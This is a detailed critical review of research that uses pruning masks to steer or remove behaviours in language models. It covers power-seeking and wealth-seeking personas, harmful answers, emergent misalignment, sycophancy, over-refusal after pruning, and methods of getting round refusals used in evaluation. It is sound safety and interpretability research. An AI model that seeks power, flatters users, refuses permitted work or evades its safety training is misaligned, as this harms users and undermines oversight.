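The AI Persona test provides the main comparison with other methods. The prompts contain a persona instruction. Retrieval looks up relevant examples of the persona in a small collection and adds them to the input. Ye and colleagues report the following accuracies, in per cent:

| Method | Power, Llama-2 | Power, Llama-3 | Wealth, Llama-2 | Wealth, Llama-3 | Hallucination, Llama-2 | Hallucination, Llama-3 |
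|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 41.0 | 45.5 | 44.0 | 47.5 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Retrieval | 45.5 | 52.5 | 50.5 | 59.0 | 64.5 | 72.5 |
| Wanda mask | 51.5 | 57.0 | 54.5 | 64.0 | 89.0 | 86.0 |
| Second-order mask | 52.0 | 59.5 | 58.5 | 65.5 | 84.5 | 87.5 |
| Contrastive Wanda mask | 54.0 | 58.5 | 66.0 | 69.5 | 95.0 | 94.0 |
| Contrastive second-order mask | 56.5 | 60.5 | 64.5 | 66.0 | 96.0 | 96.0 |
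| Supervised fine-tuning | 64.0 | 69.5 | 71.0 | 71.5 | 97.5 | 98.5 |

On Qwen2.5-14B, prompting scored 44.5 for power and 46.0 for wealth, while the best masks scored 58.0 and 67.5. Every mask scored higher than prompting but lower than fine-tuning, which beat the best mask by up to 9 points. But masks are faster to make, taking minutes rather than the hours to days that fine-tuning needs, according to Ye and colleagues.

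The power-seeking and wealth-seeking questions come from a collection Anthropic published in 2022. According to *Improving Model-Written Evals for AI Safety Benchmarking*, a post on the Alignment Forum, each question offers two answers, one of which matches the behaviour. For example, one question asks whether the model will ever be advanced enough to check its own code without a human double-checking it. Ye and colleagues also describe paired responses and call the task binary classification, so guessing would score 50%.

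Prompting scored below that for power and wealth on all three models. The scores are all multiples of 0.5, which suggests 200 questions per test. *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* (2024), which Ye's group builds on, used 200 test questions for each of these behaviours. With 200 questions and a score near 50%, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points.

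Compared with random guessing, the power-seeking results are weak. The plain masks on Llama-2 scored 51.5% and 52.0%, about what guessing would give. The best Llama-2 mask got 113 of the 200 questions right, and guessing would do at least that well about 4% of the time. That mask was the best of four, and the chance of at least one of four scoring that well by guessing is higher. The best Llama-3 mask got 121 right, which guessing would match or beat only about 0.2% of the time. For wealth-seeking, the contrastive masks scored between 64.5% and 69.5%, well beyond what guessing could explain.

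Masks made with contrastive scoring also beat their plain counterparts in all 16 comparisons across the three models, though few of the individual gains are large compared with the standard error. The choice of texts and the way of contrasting them therefore seem to matter, as well as the number of weights removed.

Scores above prompting are much less informative, because a mask could beat prompting by damaging the model. A damaged model that answered at random would score about 50%, which is 9 points above the prompted Llama-2 on power and 6 points above it on wealth. Ye and colleagues don't report a score for the full model without a prompt, so readers can't tell how far a mask moved it. They also build masks for rejecting power and wealth but don't report separate scores for them. A "reject" mask that pushed the score well below the full model's unprompted score would be strong evidence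 that a mask can move the model in a chosen direction.

The hallucination scores, 84.5% to 96.0%, are plainly not random, but they are harder to interpret. Ye and colleagues call the behaviour "hallucination-identification" and attribute the questions to Anthropic's collection, whereas *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* took its hallucination questions from a different source. One of those questions is whether NATO is a multinational rock band, and the hallucinating answer is yes. If Ye's test contained many questions like this and counted invented answers as successes, a mask that only made the model agree more often would score very well.

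The prompting baseline may also be unusually weak. Ye and colleagues list the same Llama-2 wealth scores under "base model" in a separate table that compares base models (pretrained only) with instruction-tuned ones (trained further to follow instructions). So the prompted Llama-2 was probably a base model. Prompting should work better on the instruction-tuned model, but the table gives no prompting score for it.

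Ye and colleagues show that masks also work on instruction-tuned models. Instruction tuning raised the wealth score from 54.5% to 59.5% with the Wanda mask and from 66.0% to 70.5% with its contrastive version. With the two second-order masks, the score rose by only half a point, or one question out of 200. Ye and colleagues say the personas separate even more strongly after instruction tuning, but half of their comparisons show essentially no difference.

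The other check on contrastive pruning paired power-seeking with wealth-seeking instead of power-rejecting, and contrastive scoring still helped, by 2.5 to 5.5 points. But the plain masks' scores also differed between the two experiments. On the wealth test, the plain Wanda mask got 64% with opposed personas and 56% with related ones. A plain mask uses only its own persona's texts, so the persona it is paired with should not affect its score. The 8-point gap is larger than many of the improvements the tests are meant to detect.

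### Playing a character

In the role-play test the model chooses between candidate lines for a character. These are the accuracies that Ye and colleagues report, in per cent:

| Method | *Friends* | *Harry Potter* | *Sherlock* | *The Big Bang Theory* | *The Merchant of Venice* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting, Llama-2 | 18.37 | 42.06 | 42.11 | 29.55 | 41.67 |
| Retrieval, Llama-2 | 23.47 | 45.24 | 44.74 | 34.09 | 45.83 |
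| Wanda mask, Llama-2 | 39.80 | 48.41 | 52.63 | 52.94 | 50.00 |
| Second-order mask, Llama-2 | 41.84 | 50.00 | 55.26 | 50.00 | 54.17 |
| Prompting, Llama-3 | 18.37 | 42.06 | 42.11 | 29.55 | 41.67 |
| Retrieval, Llama-3 | 30.61 | 47.62 | 50.00 | 34.09 | 45.83 |
| Wanda mask, Llama-3 | 45.91 | 54.76 | 63.16 | 55.88 | 62.50 |
| Second-order mask, Llama-3 | 51.02 | 53.97 | 60.53 | 61.76 | 70.83 |

The masks beat prompting and retrieval everywhere, and on *Friends* they more than doubled the prompting score. But the two models' prompting scores are identical to two decimal places on all five stories. Two different models would almost never get the same number of questions right five times in a row, so one row is probably a copy of the other. If so, one model has no valid prompting baseline.

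The prompting percentages also imply that the tests had 98, 126, 38, 44 and 24 questions. For *The Big Bang Theory*, however, three of the four mask scores fit 34 questions, not 44, so the masked models may have answered a different set. The test on *The Merchant of Venice* had only 24 questions, so its most impressive result, 70.83% against 41.67%, means 17 correct answers against 10. The *Friends* result is more reliable, with 41 correct answers out of 98 for the better Llama-2 mask, against 18 for prompting.

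Ye and colleagues used the same benchmark to test how many calibration examples a mask needs, trying 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The score on *Friends* rose from 29.59% with 5 examples to 33.67% with 20 and 36.73% with 100. On *The Big Bang Theory* it rose from 31.82% to 45.45% and 50.00%. They conclude that a small set is enough, and going from 20 to 100 examples added only 3 to 5 points. The column labelled *Sherlock* has a similar curve but is probably mislabelled, because its percentages fit the 126 questions of the *Harry Potter* test and not the 38 of *Sherlock*.

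Ye and colleagues do not specify whether the masked model's prompt still names the character, so it isn't clear that the mask works alone in these tests. In the closest later work, by Kim and colleagues, the prompt does name the character. They started from instruction-tuned models and had a language model score the answers from 0 to 100. On the role-play benchmark RoleBench, the full Llama-3.1-8B scored 88.82 with the persona description and no mask. Masks learned for each persona lowered this to 82.62 when they removed a quarter of the feed-forward neurons, and to 67.86 when they removed half.

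With a capable model and a full description, prompting left little room for improvement, and pruning made the role-play worse. Kim and colleagues also learned one mask from the combined data of ten personas, and it did worse than the persona's own mask in every case. Both kinds of mask removed a quarter of the neurons, so the amount of pruning does not explain the difference. This supports the idea that different characters benefit from different subnetworks, but it does not show that a mask can supply a character by itself.

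### What a mask does to the rest of the model

Ye and colleagues tested whether the Myers-Briggs masks harmed the model's other abilities, using MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, and HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a text. On MMLU, Llama-3-8B scored 37.8% without a mask, 36.9% with a Wanda mask and 36.2% with a second-order mask. On HellaSwag, it scored 67.5%, 66.8% and 65.3%, in the same order. They report a loss of 1.6% or less, but the second-order mask lowered the HellaSwag score by 2.2 points.

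The unmasked model's MMLU score is surprisingly low, 29 points below the 66.6% reported by Meta, which made the model. Guessing gives 25%. Test conditions affect such scores, but usually by less than this. Sun and colleagues measured 61.69% for the unpruned Llama-2-13B, where Meta gives 53.8%. The much larger gap here suggests that something about the test kept most of the model's knowledge from showing in its score. It also makes the small loss less reassuring, since a score not far above the guessing rate has less room to fall.

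Other studies report much larger losses from pruning. Sun and colleagues found that removing half the weights with Wanda lowered the MMLU score of Llama-2-13B from 61.69% to 55.01%, and that of Llama-2-7B from 52.08% to 39.27%. In *The Sparsity Whisperer* (2026), the score of Llama-3.1-8B, which is closely related to Ye's model, fell from 66.29% to 49.68% with Wanda and to 54.45% with SparseGPT, again at 50% sparsity, which is lower than Ye's usual 60%.

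Ye and colleagues attribute the small loss to the persona subnetwork being only a fraction of the model's capacity, with the remaining weights "untouched and remain fully dense". That explanation would fit a method that edits one small region of a network, but theirs zeroes as much as 60% of the weights (80% in one experiment) throughout the attention and feed-forward layers. The stored weights are unchanged, but while the mask is on, the model can use only the weights that the mask keeps.

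They also say their masks preserve fluency but do not report perplexity, which rose steeply when Sun and colleagues used Wanda at 70% sparsity. Ye's second-order masks switched almost as many Myers-Briggs types at 80% sparsity as at 60%. But a model can pick options on a questionnaire even if it has become much worse at writing, so the success rate alone would not show whether fluency was preserved.

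In *An Introduction to Character Training*, a lecture on shaping the personality of models, Lambert names loss of capability as the method's main drawback. Lambert notes that the reported loss is minor but does not think the method scales yet. In *DPN-LE*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues find that most methods for editing personality neurons change so many of them that performance drops significantly, and they question whether all those neurons are related to personality.

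General benchmarks also may not reveal damage to a model's ability to play a persona, which a persona mask is meant to produce. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, the best of four general-purpose pruning methods cut Llama-3.1-8B's role-play score from 88.82 to 47.98. The same pruned model's score on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell only from 0.81 to 0.78.

### Choosing an answer and behaving that way

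Most of these scores come from a model choosing among prewritten answers. Ye and colleagues concede that the Myers-Briggs questionnaire "is not a validated psychometric test", but defend it as a standard measure of differences in style, widely used in earlier research on personas. It may be adequate for that purpose, but a model that picks "I prefer quiet evenings" is not necessarily more reserved in conversation.

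*Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) cites research that found only weak correlations, roughly 0 to 0.20, between people's self-reports and their behaviour in tests of the same trait. The link is no stronger in language models. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 questionnaire items about things language models do, such as refusing too often or adding unrequested disclaimers. Each model answered every item 30 times, and 151 people rated 2,500 samples of the models' open-ended answers.

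The questionnaire gave very consistent results, but the average correlation between the models' self-descriptions and the human ratings was only 0.09. Verbosity was a partial exception, at 0.40. Contreras built the questionnaire from the behaviour of language models, so poor translation from human psychology cannot explain the low correlation.

Those correlations compare different models, whereas Ye's experiments change one model, so the question here is whether an intervention that changes the questionnaire score also changes behaviour. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) offers more direct evidence, since it compared the questionnaire answers of 12 open models with their behaviour. According to the summary in *Your LLM, Your Style*, persona prompts shifted the traits that models reported without the change in behaviour that human research would predict. Masks might do better than prompts,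 since they act on everything the model writes, but the questionnaire can't show whether they do.

The power-seeking and wealth-seeking questions share this limitation, because they ask a model what it would want or do. They are also sensitive to wording. *Improving Model-Written Evals for AI Safety Benchmarking* compared the human-written and model-written questions in Anthropic's collection. Claude 3 Haiku gave the power-seeking answer to 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the model-written ones. The post also lists errors, including missing answer choices and wrong answer keys.

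A model's choice of option may not match what it writes next. *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* includes a question about whether to keep buried gold secret or report it to the authorities. The researchers filled in the greedy option for Llama-2-7B-chat and added a wealth-seeking steering vector to its activations, but the model then wrote that it could not recommend claiming the treasure.

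Ye and colleagues also print some free text, which is closer to behaviour. When they asked masked models for their Myers-Briggs type, the answers gave the type that the mask was for, with long descriptions that read like summaries from a personality website. They also asked whether profit is a company's most important goal. The prompted model's answer was yes, with the qualification that profit should not be the only goal, while the answer with a plain Wanda mask was simply yes. The contrastive Wanda mask had scored much higher on the wealth test, but it produced a more qualified answer, that profit should be "one of its primary goals".

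They chose these examples themselves and report no ratings of free text by people who did not know which mask was in use. Kim and colleagues did ask 50 people to rank the writing of five pruned models for qualities that included fidelity to the character. The models with persona-specific masks came first, with an average rank of 1.59, but their prompts also described the character.

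## Can a behaviour be removed by deleting a few weights?

Persona masks remove so much of a model that it is hard to separate the effect of the persona from that of the damage. Deleting a tiny share of the weights largely avoids this problem, because deleting the same number at random does almost nothing. Researchers have used such deletions to reduce harmful answers and deference to users' mistakes. But the deletions also unintentionally change related behaviour, and further training can largely reverse their intended effects.

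### Harmful answers

Orgad and colleagues deleted 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, chosen with the gradient score, from Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion weights. All three were instruction-tuned. A classifier then rated their answers to harmful requests from 0 (a refusal or a harmless answer) to 1 (a specific and fully compliant answer). These models normally refuse such requests, which could hide an ability they still have, so the researchers used several known methods of getting round refusals, including for the first row and the last two rows of this table:

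| | Llama, full | Llama, pruned | Qwen-14B, full | Qwen-14B, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of answers (0–1) | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Accuracy on trivia questions | 68% | 64% | 69% | 65% |
| Perplexity | 6.8 | 7.1 | 5.2 | 5.6 |
| Average on language and reasoning tests | 63% | 58% | 66% | 62% |
| Explaining why a request is harmful (1–5) | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| Harmless requests labelled harmful | 2% | 32% | 0% | 8% |

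The harmful requests in this table come from the same collection as the examples used to choose the weights. Pruning had a smaller effect when the researchers used requests from another collection and also disabled the models' refusals. Llama's score fell from 0.67 to 0.35, and the pruned Qwen models scored 0.13 and 0.46. The researchers also compared full and pruned models using five other methods of getting round refusals. Pruning lowered harmfulness in all 12 comparisons, by 32% to more than 99%, and by over 75% in nine of them.

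Pruning modestly lowered scores on most standard tests of other abilities. Scores for following instructions fell most, partly because the pruned models refused too often. On harmless questions about personal finance, Llama's refusal rate rose from 2.3% to 70.1%. The Qwen models still answered most of these questions, but the 14-billion-weight model apologised first in 73% of cases. Orgad and colleagues conclude that pruned models can still recognise and explain harm. This is broadly true for harmful requests, but Llama also labelled about a third of harmless requests as harmful.

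Pruning also reduced harmfulness in models whose refusals the researchers had disabled, so more frequent refusal does not fully explain the drop in harmful answers. Those models often produced repetitive or incoherent text instead. Their answers to trivia questions were about as coherent as before, so pruning had not damaged their writing in general.

Orgad and colleagues ran two controls to test whether the choice of weights matters. In the first, they deleted random weights, matching the original selection in number and size within each table of weights. This changed neither harmfulness nor general ability. In the second, they kept the top-ranked weights and deleted the next group in the ranking. Harmfulness fell, but by less than when they deleted the top-ranked weights, and the difference was largest in the Qwen models and the hardest tests. The ranking therefore identifies influential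 weights, but no sharp boundary separates weights that support harmful answers from those that do not.

Different kinds of harmful answers depend on some of the same weights. The researchers chose which weights to prune using one category, such as malware, and tested the pruned model on another, such as hate speech, after excluding examples that belonged to both. The model gave substantially fewer harmful answers for almost every pair of categories. The weights chosen for different harm categories also overlapped with each other, but hardly at all with those chosen for trivia questions.

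The method could not isolate factual knowledge in the same way. When Orgad and colleagues deleted the weights that best supported correct trivia answers, harmful answers declined roughly in proportion to trivia accuracy. Evidently the method can't separate every ability from the rest of the model.

The weights behind harmful answers are spread across many layers. In Llama, it took at least 16 neighbouring layers out of 32 to reproduce the full effect. In the Qwen models, half of the layers were not enough. Refusals can also depend on a small share of a model's weights, so pruning can weaken safety training as well as reinforce it.

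### "Unsafe tickets"

Si and colleagues removed about 3% of the weights, thousands of times the share that Orgad's group removed. Si's group hypothesises that sparse subnetworks responsible for unsafe behaviour, which they call "unsafe tickets", survive safety training, and that pruning them leaves a "safety ticket".

| | Unsafe answers | Refusals of harmless requests | Answer quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
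| Mistral-7B, full | 22.8% | 22.7% | 8.07 |
| Mistral-7B, pruned | 1.17% | 46.0% | 7.13 |
| Mistral-Nemo (12B), full | 24.2% | 17.7% | 8.78 |
| Mistral-Nemo (12B), pruned | 4.33% | 25.3% | 7.67 |
| Mistral-Small (23B), full | 15.8% | 16.3% | 8.90 |
| Mistral-Small (23B), pruned | 3.83% | 24.3% | 8.06 |

The harmless requests looked suspicious, which made them a demanding test of excessive caution. Removing the weights in steps was important. When Si and colleagues removed 3% of the weights uniformly in one pass, Mistral-7B still gave unsafe answers 11.2% of the time, and its answer quality fell to 2.70.

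Much of the improvement comes from more frequent refusals. Mistral-7B's refusal rate on harmful requests rose from 55.7% to 93.2%. Si and colleagues found that pruning barely changed how well the model predicted the words of an unsafe prompt, but it made the first word of an unsafe answer less likely and refusal phrases more likely.

This is useful for making a model safer, but it is weak evidence for an unsafe ticket, meaning a subnetwork that can produce unsafe answers by itself. The experiments did not disable the model's refusals, which may have hidden a surviving ability to write unsafe answers. They also did not compare the results with deleting a random 3% of the weights, or run the removed weights by themselves, so the results don't show that those weights could do anything alone.

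### Safety training makes harmful answers easier to separate

Orgad and colleagues found that the separation between harmful answers and other abilities is mostly a product of later training. They pruned versions of OLMo-3-7B from successive stages of its training and recorded the largest cut in harmfulness that cost no more than five percentage points of trivia accuracy:

| Training stage | Cut in harmfulness | Cut with refusals disabled |
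|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 37.1% | – |
| Mid-training | 46.4% | – |
| Training on long texts | 70.4% | – |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 82.4% | 38.5% |
| Training on preferred answers | 98.0% | 83.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 72.8% |

The last column applies only to the versions trained to follow instructions. After fine-tuning on example answers, pruning worked mainly by making the model refuse more, but after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, pruning still worked well with refusals disabled. If a loss of ten points of trivia accuracy is allowed, the last two stages reach 94.1% and 95.6%, and the dip in the last row disappears.

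Other models show a similar pattern. For the same small loss of accuracy, the reduction was 47.5% in the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B and 92.2% in its instruction-tuned version. It was already over 93% in the pretrained Qwen models, but they also refused many requests, which suggests that their pretraining data contained examples of refusal. With refusals disabled, the reduction was only 12.2% in Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had no explicit safety training.

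Orgad and colleagues infer that safety training makes harmful answers depend on fewer weights. They acknowledge that they did not control the training, so they can't fully separate its effect from that of further training in general. The results also varied with model size. In a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, they could not reduce harmful answers without a matching loss of ability, while the 14- and 32-billion-weight models allowed the cleanest separation between the two.

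### Deleting weights and keeping only those weights

Deleting a set of weights tests whether they are necessary for a behaviour. Keeping only those weights tests whether they are sufficient, and the two tests can give opposite results.

If a signal has to pass through weight A and then weight B, deleting either one blocks it. Both weights are therefore necessary, but neither is sufficient. If the signal can instead pass through either A or B, each is sufficient, and deleting one may change little because the other still works.

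Orgad's experiment tests the model with the weights deleted, so it shows that they are necessary for harmful answers. They are not sufficient, because the model collapses without the rest. A harmful answer also requires grammar, factual knowledge and an understanding of the request, which depend on weights that ordinary answers need too.

A persona mask is closer to a test of whether a subset of weights is sufficient to produce the persona's answers. The mask keeps perhaps 40% of the weights, including many that support language in general. Even if this subset is sufficient, others might be too. In BERT, for example, subnetworks assembled mostly from discarded components still learned tasks fairly well after fine-tuning.

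Success on one test is therefore weak evidence about the other. Deleting 0.001% of a model's weights to make it less harmful does not yield a small harmful subnetwork that one could extract and run. A subnetwork that gives introverted answers may also contain no small group of weights whose deletion would make the full model less introverted.

### Relearning after pruning

The pruned weights are also necessary for the behaviour only until the model is trained further. When Orgad and colleagues trained the pruned models on a few dozen harmful examples, harmfulness scores largely recovered. So few examples could not have supplied the knowledge needed to answer a separate collection of requests, so most of that knowledge must have survived the pruning.

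The behaviour did not fully return, however. A second model rated how useful the answers would be to someone with bad intentions. After the same training, the median score of the unpruned models was 9 out of 10, while more of the pruned models' answers scored between 1 and 4. Some had the form of a harmful answer, such as a numbered list, but no usable content.

Research on unlearning, which tries to make a model forget particular information, uses similar tests. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) describes training an edited model on paragraphs that discuss a concept but leave out the answers to the test questions. If the model can then answer those questions, the edit suppressed the knowledge rather than removing it, because the new training did not supply the answers.

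*Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) reports a more direct test, which trains the model on a memorised secret itself. After edits at four places, the secret returned within one to three training steps, compared with two for the unedited model. The paper concludes that a secret that returns in one step was never removed. A fast return is good evidence of this only if a model that had never seen the secret would take longer to learn it, because training on the secret also teaches it.

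Training on unrelated material can also restore a removed behaviour. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) reports that erased logical clauses re-emerged after such training, and that the weights moved along nearly the same line as during the erasure, which random drift would not explain. After Orgad and colleagues trained their pruned models further on harmless examples, the 32-billion-weight Qwen model was only 32% less harmful than the unpruned one, though the Llama model was still 88% less harmful.

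### Preventing misalignment from spreading

Pruning before training can also affect what the training does. In emergent misalignment, training a model on narrow bad examples makes it misaligned more broadly. A model trained to give bad medical advice might, for instance, start recommending theft to someone who asks about their marriage. Orgad and colleagues looked for weights that support this spread:

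1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on 5,000 examples of bad advice in one field: medicine, extreme sports or finance.
2. Have this copy answer another 1,000 questions from the same field.
3. Score the original model's weights on those answers and delete the highest-ranked ones, at most 0.01% of the total, while protecting weights that ordinary tasks need.
4. Fine-tune the pruned original on the same 5,000 examples and ask it open-ended questions.

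An answer counted as emergent misalignment only if it was coherent, clearly misaligned and outside the field of the training examples. Pruning substantially reduced such answers in all three models and all three fields. The pruned models still learned to give bad advice within the training field about as readily as the unpruned ones, so pruning had not simply blocked learning.

Deleting weights chosen with one field often also reduced the misalignment caused by training on another. This is stronger evidence than the reduction within the same field, because the researchers had set the amount of pruning to minimise misalignment there. Random deletions didn't reduce misalignment. Deleting the weights behind harmful answers helped only occasionally, so harmful answers and this misalignment seem to depend largely on different weights. Pruning sometimes harmed other abilities, and pruning for extreme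 sports markedly reduced the 14-billion-weight Qwen model's coding ability.

Longer training might still bring the misalignment back. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) reports that blocking some internal features during training suppressed emergent misalignment for one pass through the data, but the misalignment returned with enough further training. Its tests suggest that earlier layers had developed other representations that bypassed the block. The method constrains activations instead of deleting weights, but further training may also bypass a fixed set of deletions.

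Emergent misalignment is sensitive to the training data. According to *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to reverse it almost immediately, but this was largely due to differences in answer length. When answer lengths were matched, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. Orgad's three sets of examples came from one earlier study, so the result would be more convincing if it also held on data constructed differently.

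### Sycophancy and useful updating

Factual sycophancy is the tendency to abandon a correct answer because a user appears to believe a wrong one. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, used a similar pruning method to delete just 1,000 weights from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, or about one in ten million. They chose the weights using 512 examples in which the model had given way to the user. These are the percentages of new questions on which each model then gave way:

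| Pressure from the user | Llama, full | Llama, pruned | Llama, random | Qwen, full | Qwen, pruned | Qwen, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording used to choose the weights | 57.4 | 37.5 | 57.4 | 51.3 | 29.4 | 50.8 |
| Challenge after the model has answered | 84.7 | 48.6 | 84.7 | 38.1 | 14.8 | 37.9 |
| Argument for the wrong answer | 89.7 | 55.4 | 89.3 | 72.1 | 45.5 | 72.6 |

Pruning cut sycophancy by roughly a third to three fifths and barely changed most other abilities. With the wording in the first row, a prompt telling the model not to be overly agreeable worked better than pruning on Llama, lowering its sycophancy rate to 21.8%, but it lowered Qwen's only to 48.3%.

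The pruned models also responded less to good evidence. Shapira and colleagues took questions that a model had got wrong and added the right answer, attributed to a reliable source such as a textbook or an expert. They measured how much this raised the log-odds of the right answer, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is its probability. In Llama, pruning reduced the average rise from 6.14 to 2.86. A rise of 6.14 would take an answer's probability from 10% to 98%, while a rise of 2.86 would take it to only 66%.

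In Llama, a user's wrong claim raised the log-odds of the wrong answer by 5.59 before pruning and 3.63 afterwards, a 35% drop. Pruning weakened the effect of useful corrections more, by 53%. The balance was better in Qwen, where pruning weakened the effect of useful corrections by 25% and of false claims by 42%.

The same weights seem to support both kinds of updating. When the researchers chose 1,000 weights using only claims from reliable sources, 30% of them in Qwen and 39% in Llama were also in the sycophancy selection. Repeating the sycophancy selection with different examples gave overlaps of 70% and 85%, about the most one could expect. Weights chosen for factual recall overlapped with the sycophancy selection by only about 1%.

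Larger, unpruned models show a similar connection. Claude Opus 5 adopted users' suggestions 21% of the time and those of credible sources 27% of the time, while the figures for Claude Sonnet 5 were 78% and 98%, respectively. Shapira and colleagues argue that sycophancy is partly an excess of a generally useful tendency to revise answers in response to new information. If so, an intervention that reduces sycophancy may also make a model less likely to revise its answers when it should, and researchers should measure both effects.

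Removal may be more complete in smaller models. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) reports that deleting 20 neurons from Qwen3.5-2B reduced the share of factual questions it answered sycophantically from 36.7% to zero. The test had only 30 questions, so the true rate could still be as high as 10%. Sycophancy was more spread out in the larger Qwen3-4B, but that model also belongs to a different generation.

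Other forms of sycophancy may depend on other weights. Shapira's group found no consistent reduction in excessive praise for users' work or validation of their views. The average score for positive feedback, where lower means less flattery, rose from 49.4 to 49.9 in Llama and from 42.2 to 47.9 in Qwen.

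## Is the subnetwork a real part of the model or a product of the search?

A search for a subnetwork always returns one, so finding one doesn't prove that the model has a separate mechanism for the persona. For example, a rule that keeps the top 40% of weights in every row will produce a subnetwork even if the calibration texts are random strings of words. A change in the model's answers doesn't prove it either, because deleting weights can change answers for reasons unrelated to the persona.

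Neuroscience has had a similar problem. In 2009, researchers showed a dead salmon in a brain scanner photographs of people. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to predict the emotional situations in the photographs, because the analysis did not correct for the number of comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that research on the inner workings of neural networks has the same weakness. Several popular methods produce plausible explanations even for networks whose weights are still random. The paper calls for researchers to test each finding against an explicit alternative.

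If a mask isolates a real mechanism, repeating the search with another random seed or another sample of texts should produce roughly the same mask. Masks for behaviours that share machinery should overlap more than chance predicts, and similar behaviours should have more similar masks than dissimilar behaviours do. The effect should also persist when researchers disable the other weights by a method other than setting them to zero.

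### How much do random masks overlap?

Suppose two random masks each keep a share p of the weights. Both masks keep a share p² of all weights, and at least one of them keeps 2p − p². The Jaccard overlap expected by chance is therefore

p² / (2p − p²) = p / (2 − p)

If two masks each keep a fraction p of the weights, and p is more than half, they must share at least 2p − 1 of all weights. The smallest possible Jaccard overlap is also 2p − 1.

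| Share each mask keeps | Overlap by chance | Smallest possible overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| 75% | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| 40% | 0.25 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.11 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.005 | 0 |
| 0.5% | 0.0025 | 0 |

Ye and colleagues reported an overlap between power-seeking and wealth-seeking masks of 0.40 with Wanda, 0.24 with the second-order variant, and 0.18 and 0.16 with the contrastive methods. They don't state the sparsity for this comparison, but elsewhere they tried 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. If all four methods used the same sparsity, it can't have been 20% or 40%, because the overlap would be at least 0.60 at 20% sparsity and at least 0.20 at 40%. It was most likely 60%, which they used for their main Myers-Briggs results. At that sparsity, the overlap expected by chance is 0.25.

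At that sparsity, only the plain Wanda masks share more weights than expected by chance. About 57% of the weights in one mask are also in the other, compared with 40% for random masks. Ye and colleagues write that the plain subnetworks share "a moderate activation core", but the second-order masks overlap slightly less than random ones would. This comparison depends on the missing sparsity figure, because at 80% sparsity all four overlaps would be above chance.

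The contrastive masks have low overlap largely because their scoring favours weights whose inputs differ between the two personas. The gap between the two plain methods is harder to explain, because in theory they rank weights in nearly the same way. Details of the search therefore seem to have a large effect on which weights the two personas appear to share.

Even for the Wanda masks, an overlap above chance proves little, because the Wanda score depends partly on the size of each weight, which is the same for every persona. Masks made from two unrelated texts would probably also overlap by more than 0.25. A better baseline would be the overlap between a power-seeking mask and a mask made from neutral text.

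The Myers-Briggs masks for opposed traits disagree on only about 1% of positions, whereas two random masks that each keep 40% of the weights would disagree on 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 48%. Some of that 1% could come from the sentences used for calibration. Comparing two introversion masks made from different sentences would show how much, but Ye and colleagues used one fixed seed and don't report such a comparison. Some of the difference must matter, since the masks produced the intended type far more often than chance would. But Ye and colleagues also infer that the model encodes introversion and extraversion more strongly than intuition and sensing, because the first pair's masks differ more. That inference is hard to accept without knowing how much masks for the same trait differ.

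Overlap is much more informative when the selections are tiny. Two random selections of 1,000 weights from Llama's eight billion would share about 0.0001 weights on average, so the 85% overlap that Shapira's group found between sycophancy selections made from different examples is far above chance. The tiny overlap between these selections and weights chosen for factual recall is a useful control, because some weights might score highly on any task. The selections of attention heads in BERT were much less repeatable, since different heads survived when Prasanna's group changed the random starting weights of the output layer.

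### Do similar personas have similar masks?

Kim and colleagues ran more of these checks on persona masks. Their method, Persona-Pruner, learns which feed-forward neurons to keep from answers rewritten in the persona's voice. These are the average role-play scores, out of 100, on RoleBench:

| Model | Full model | Persona mask, 25% removed | Best general pruning method, about 25% | Persona mask, 50% removed |
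|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 83.35 | 81.20 | 48.43 | 52.82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 88.82 | 82.62 | 47.98 | 67.86 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.51 | 80.89 | 35.68 | 68.07 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.79 | 84.33 | 67.12 | 77.89 |

The persona masks did far better than general pruning, but the comparison also depends on the data used to learn them. On a second role-play test, the smaller Llama scored 80.19 with a mask learned from the rewritten answers. When Kim and colleagues used the same instructions with the ordinary answers, the score fell to 39.36. So the choice of which neurons to keep depends heavily on the voice of the training answers, as it should if the masks are specific to personas.

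In the Qwen models, removing neurons greatly improved the role-play. The full Qwen2.5-3B scored 45.51 with the persona's description in its prompt, so the mask did more than preserve the prompted model's behaviour. Kim and colleagues suggest that the persona data identified a subnetwork better suited to the character. But the search could learn a writing style from thousands of examples, and a much larger Llama model produced the rewritten answers. Some of the gain may come from fitting the mask to that model's style, which doesn't require a separate persona mechanism in Qwen.

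Kim and colleagues learned a mask on Llama-3.2-3B for each of ten personas, such as a financial analyst and a software developer, and calculated the overlap between masks for all 45 pairs. Each mask kept 75% of the neurons, so the overlap expected by chance is 0.60. They also measured how similar the personas' descriptions were, using a separate model that turns text into vectors.

Kim and colleagues found that pairs of personas with similar descriptions tended to have more similar masks, with a correlation of 0.645. This is a fairly strong relationship, accounting for about 42% of the variation in mask overlap. But the 45 pairs are not independent evidence, because they come from only ten personas, each of which appears in nine pairs.

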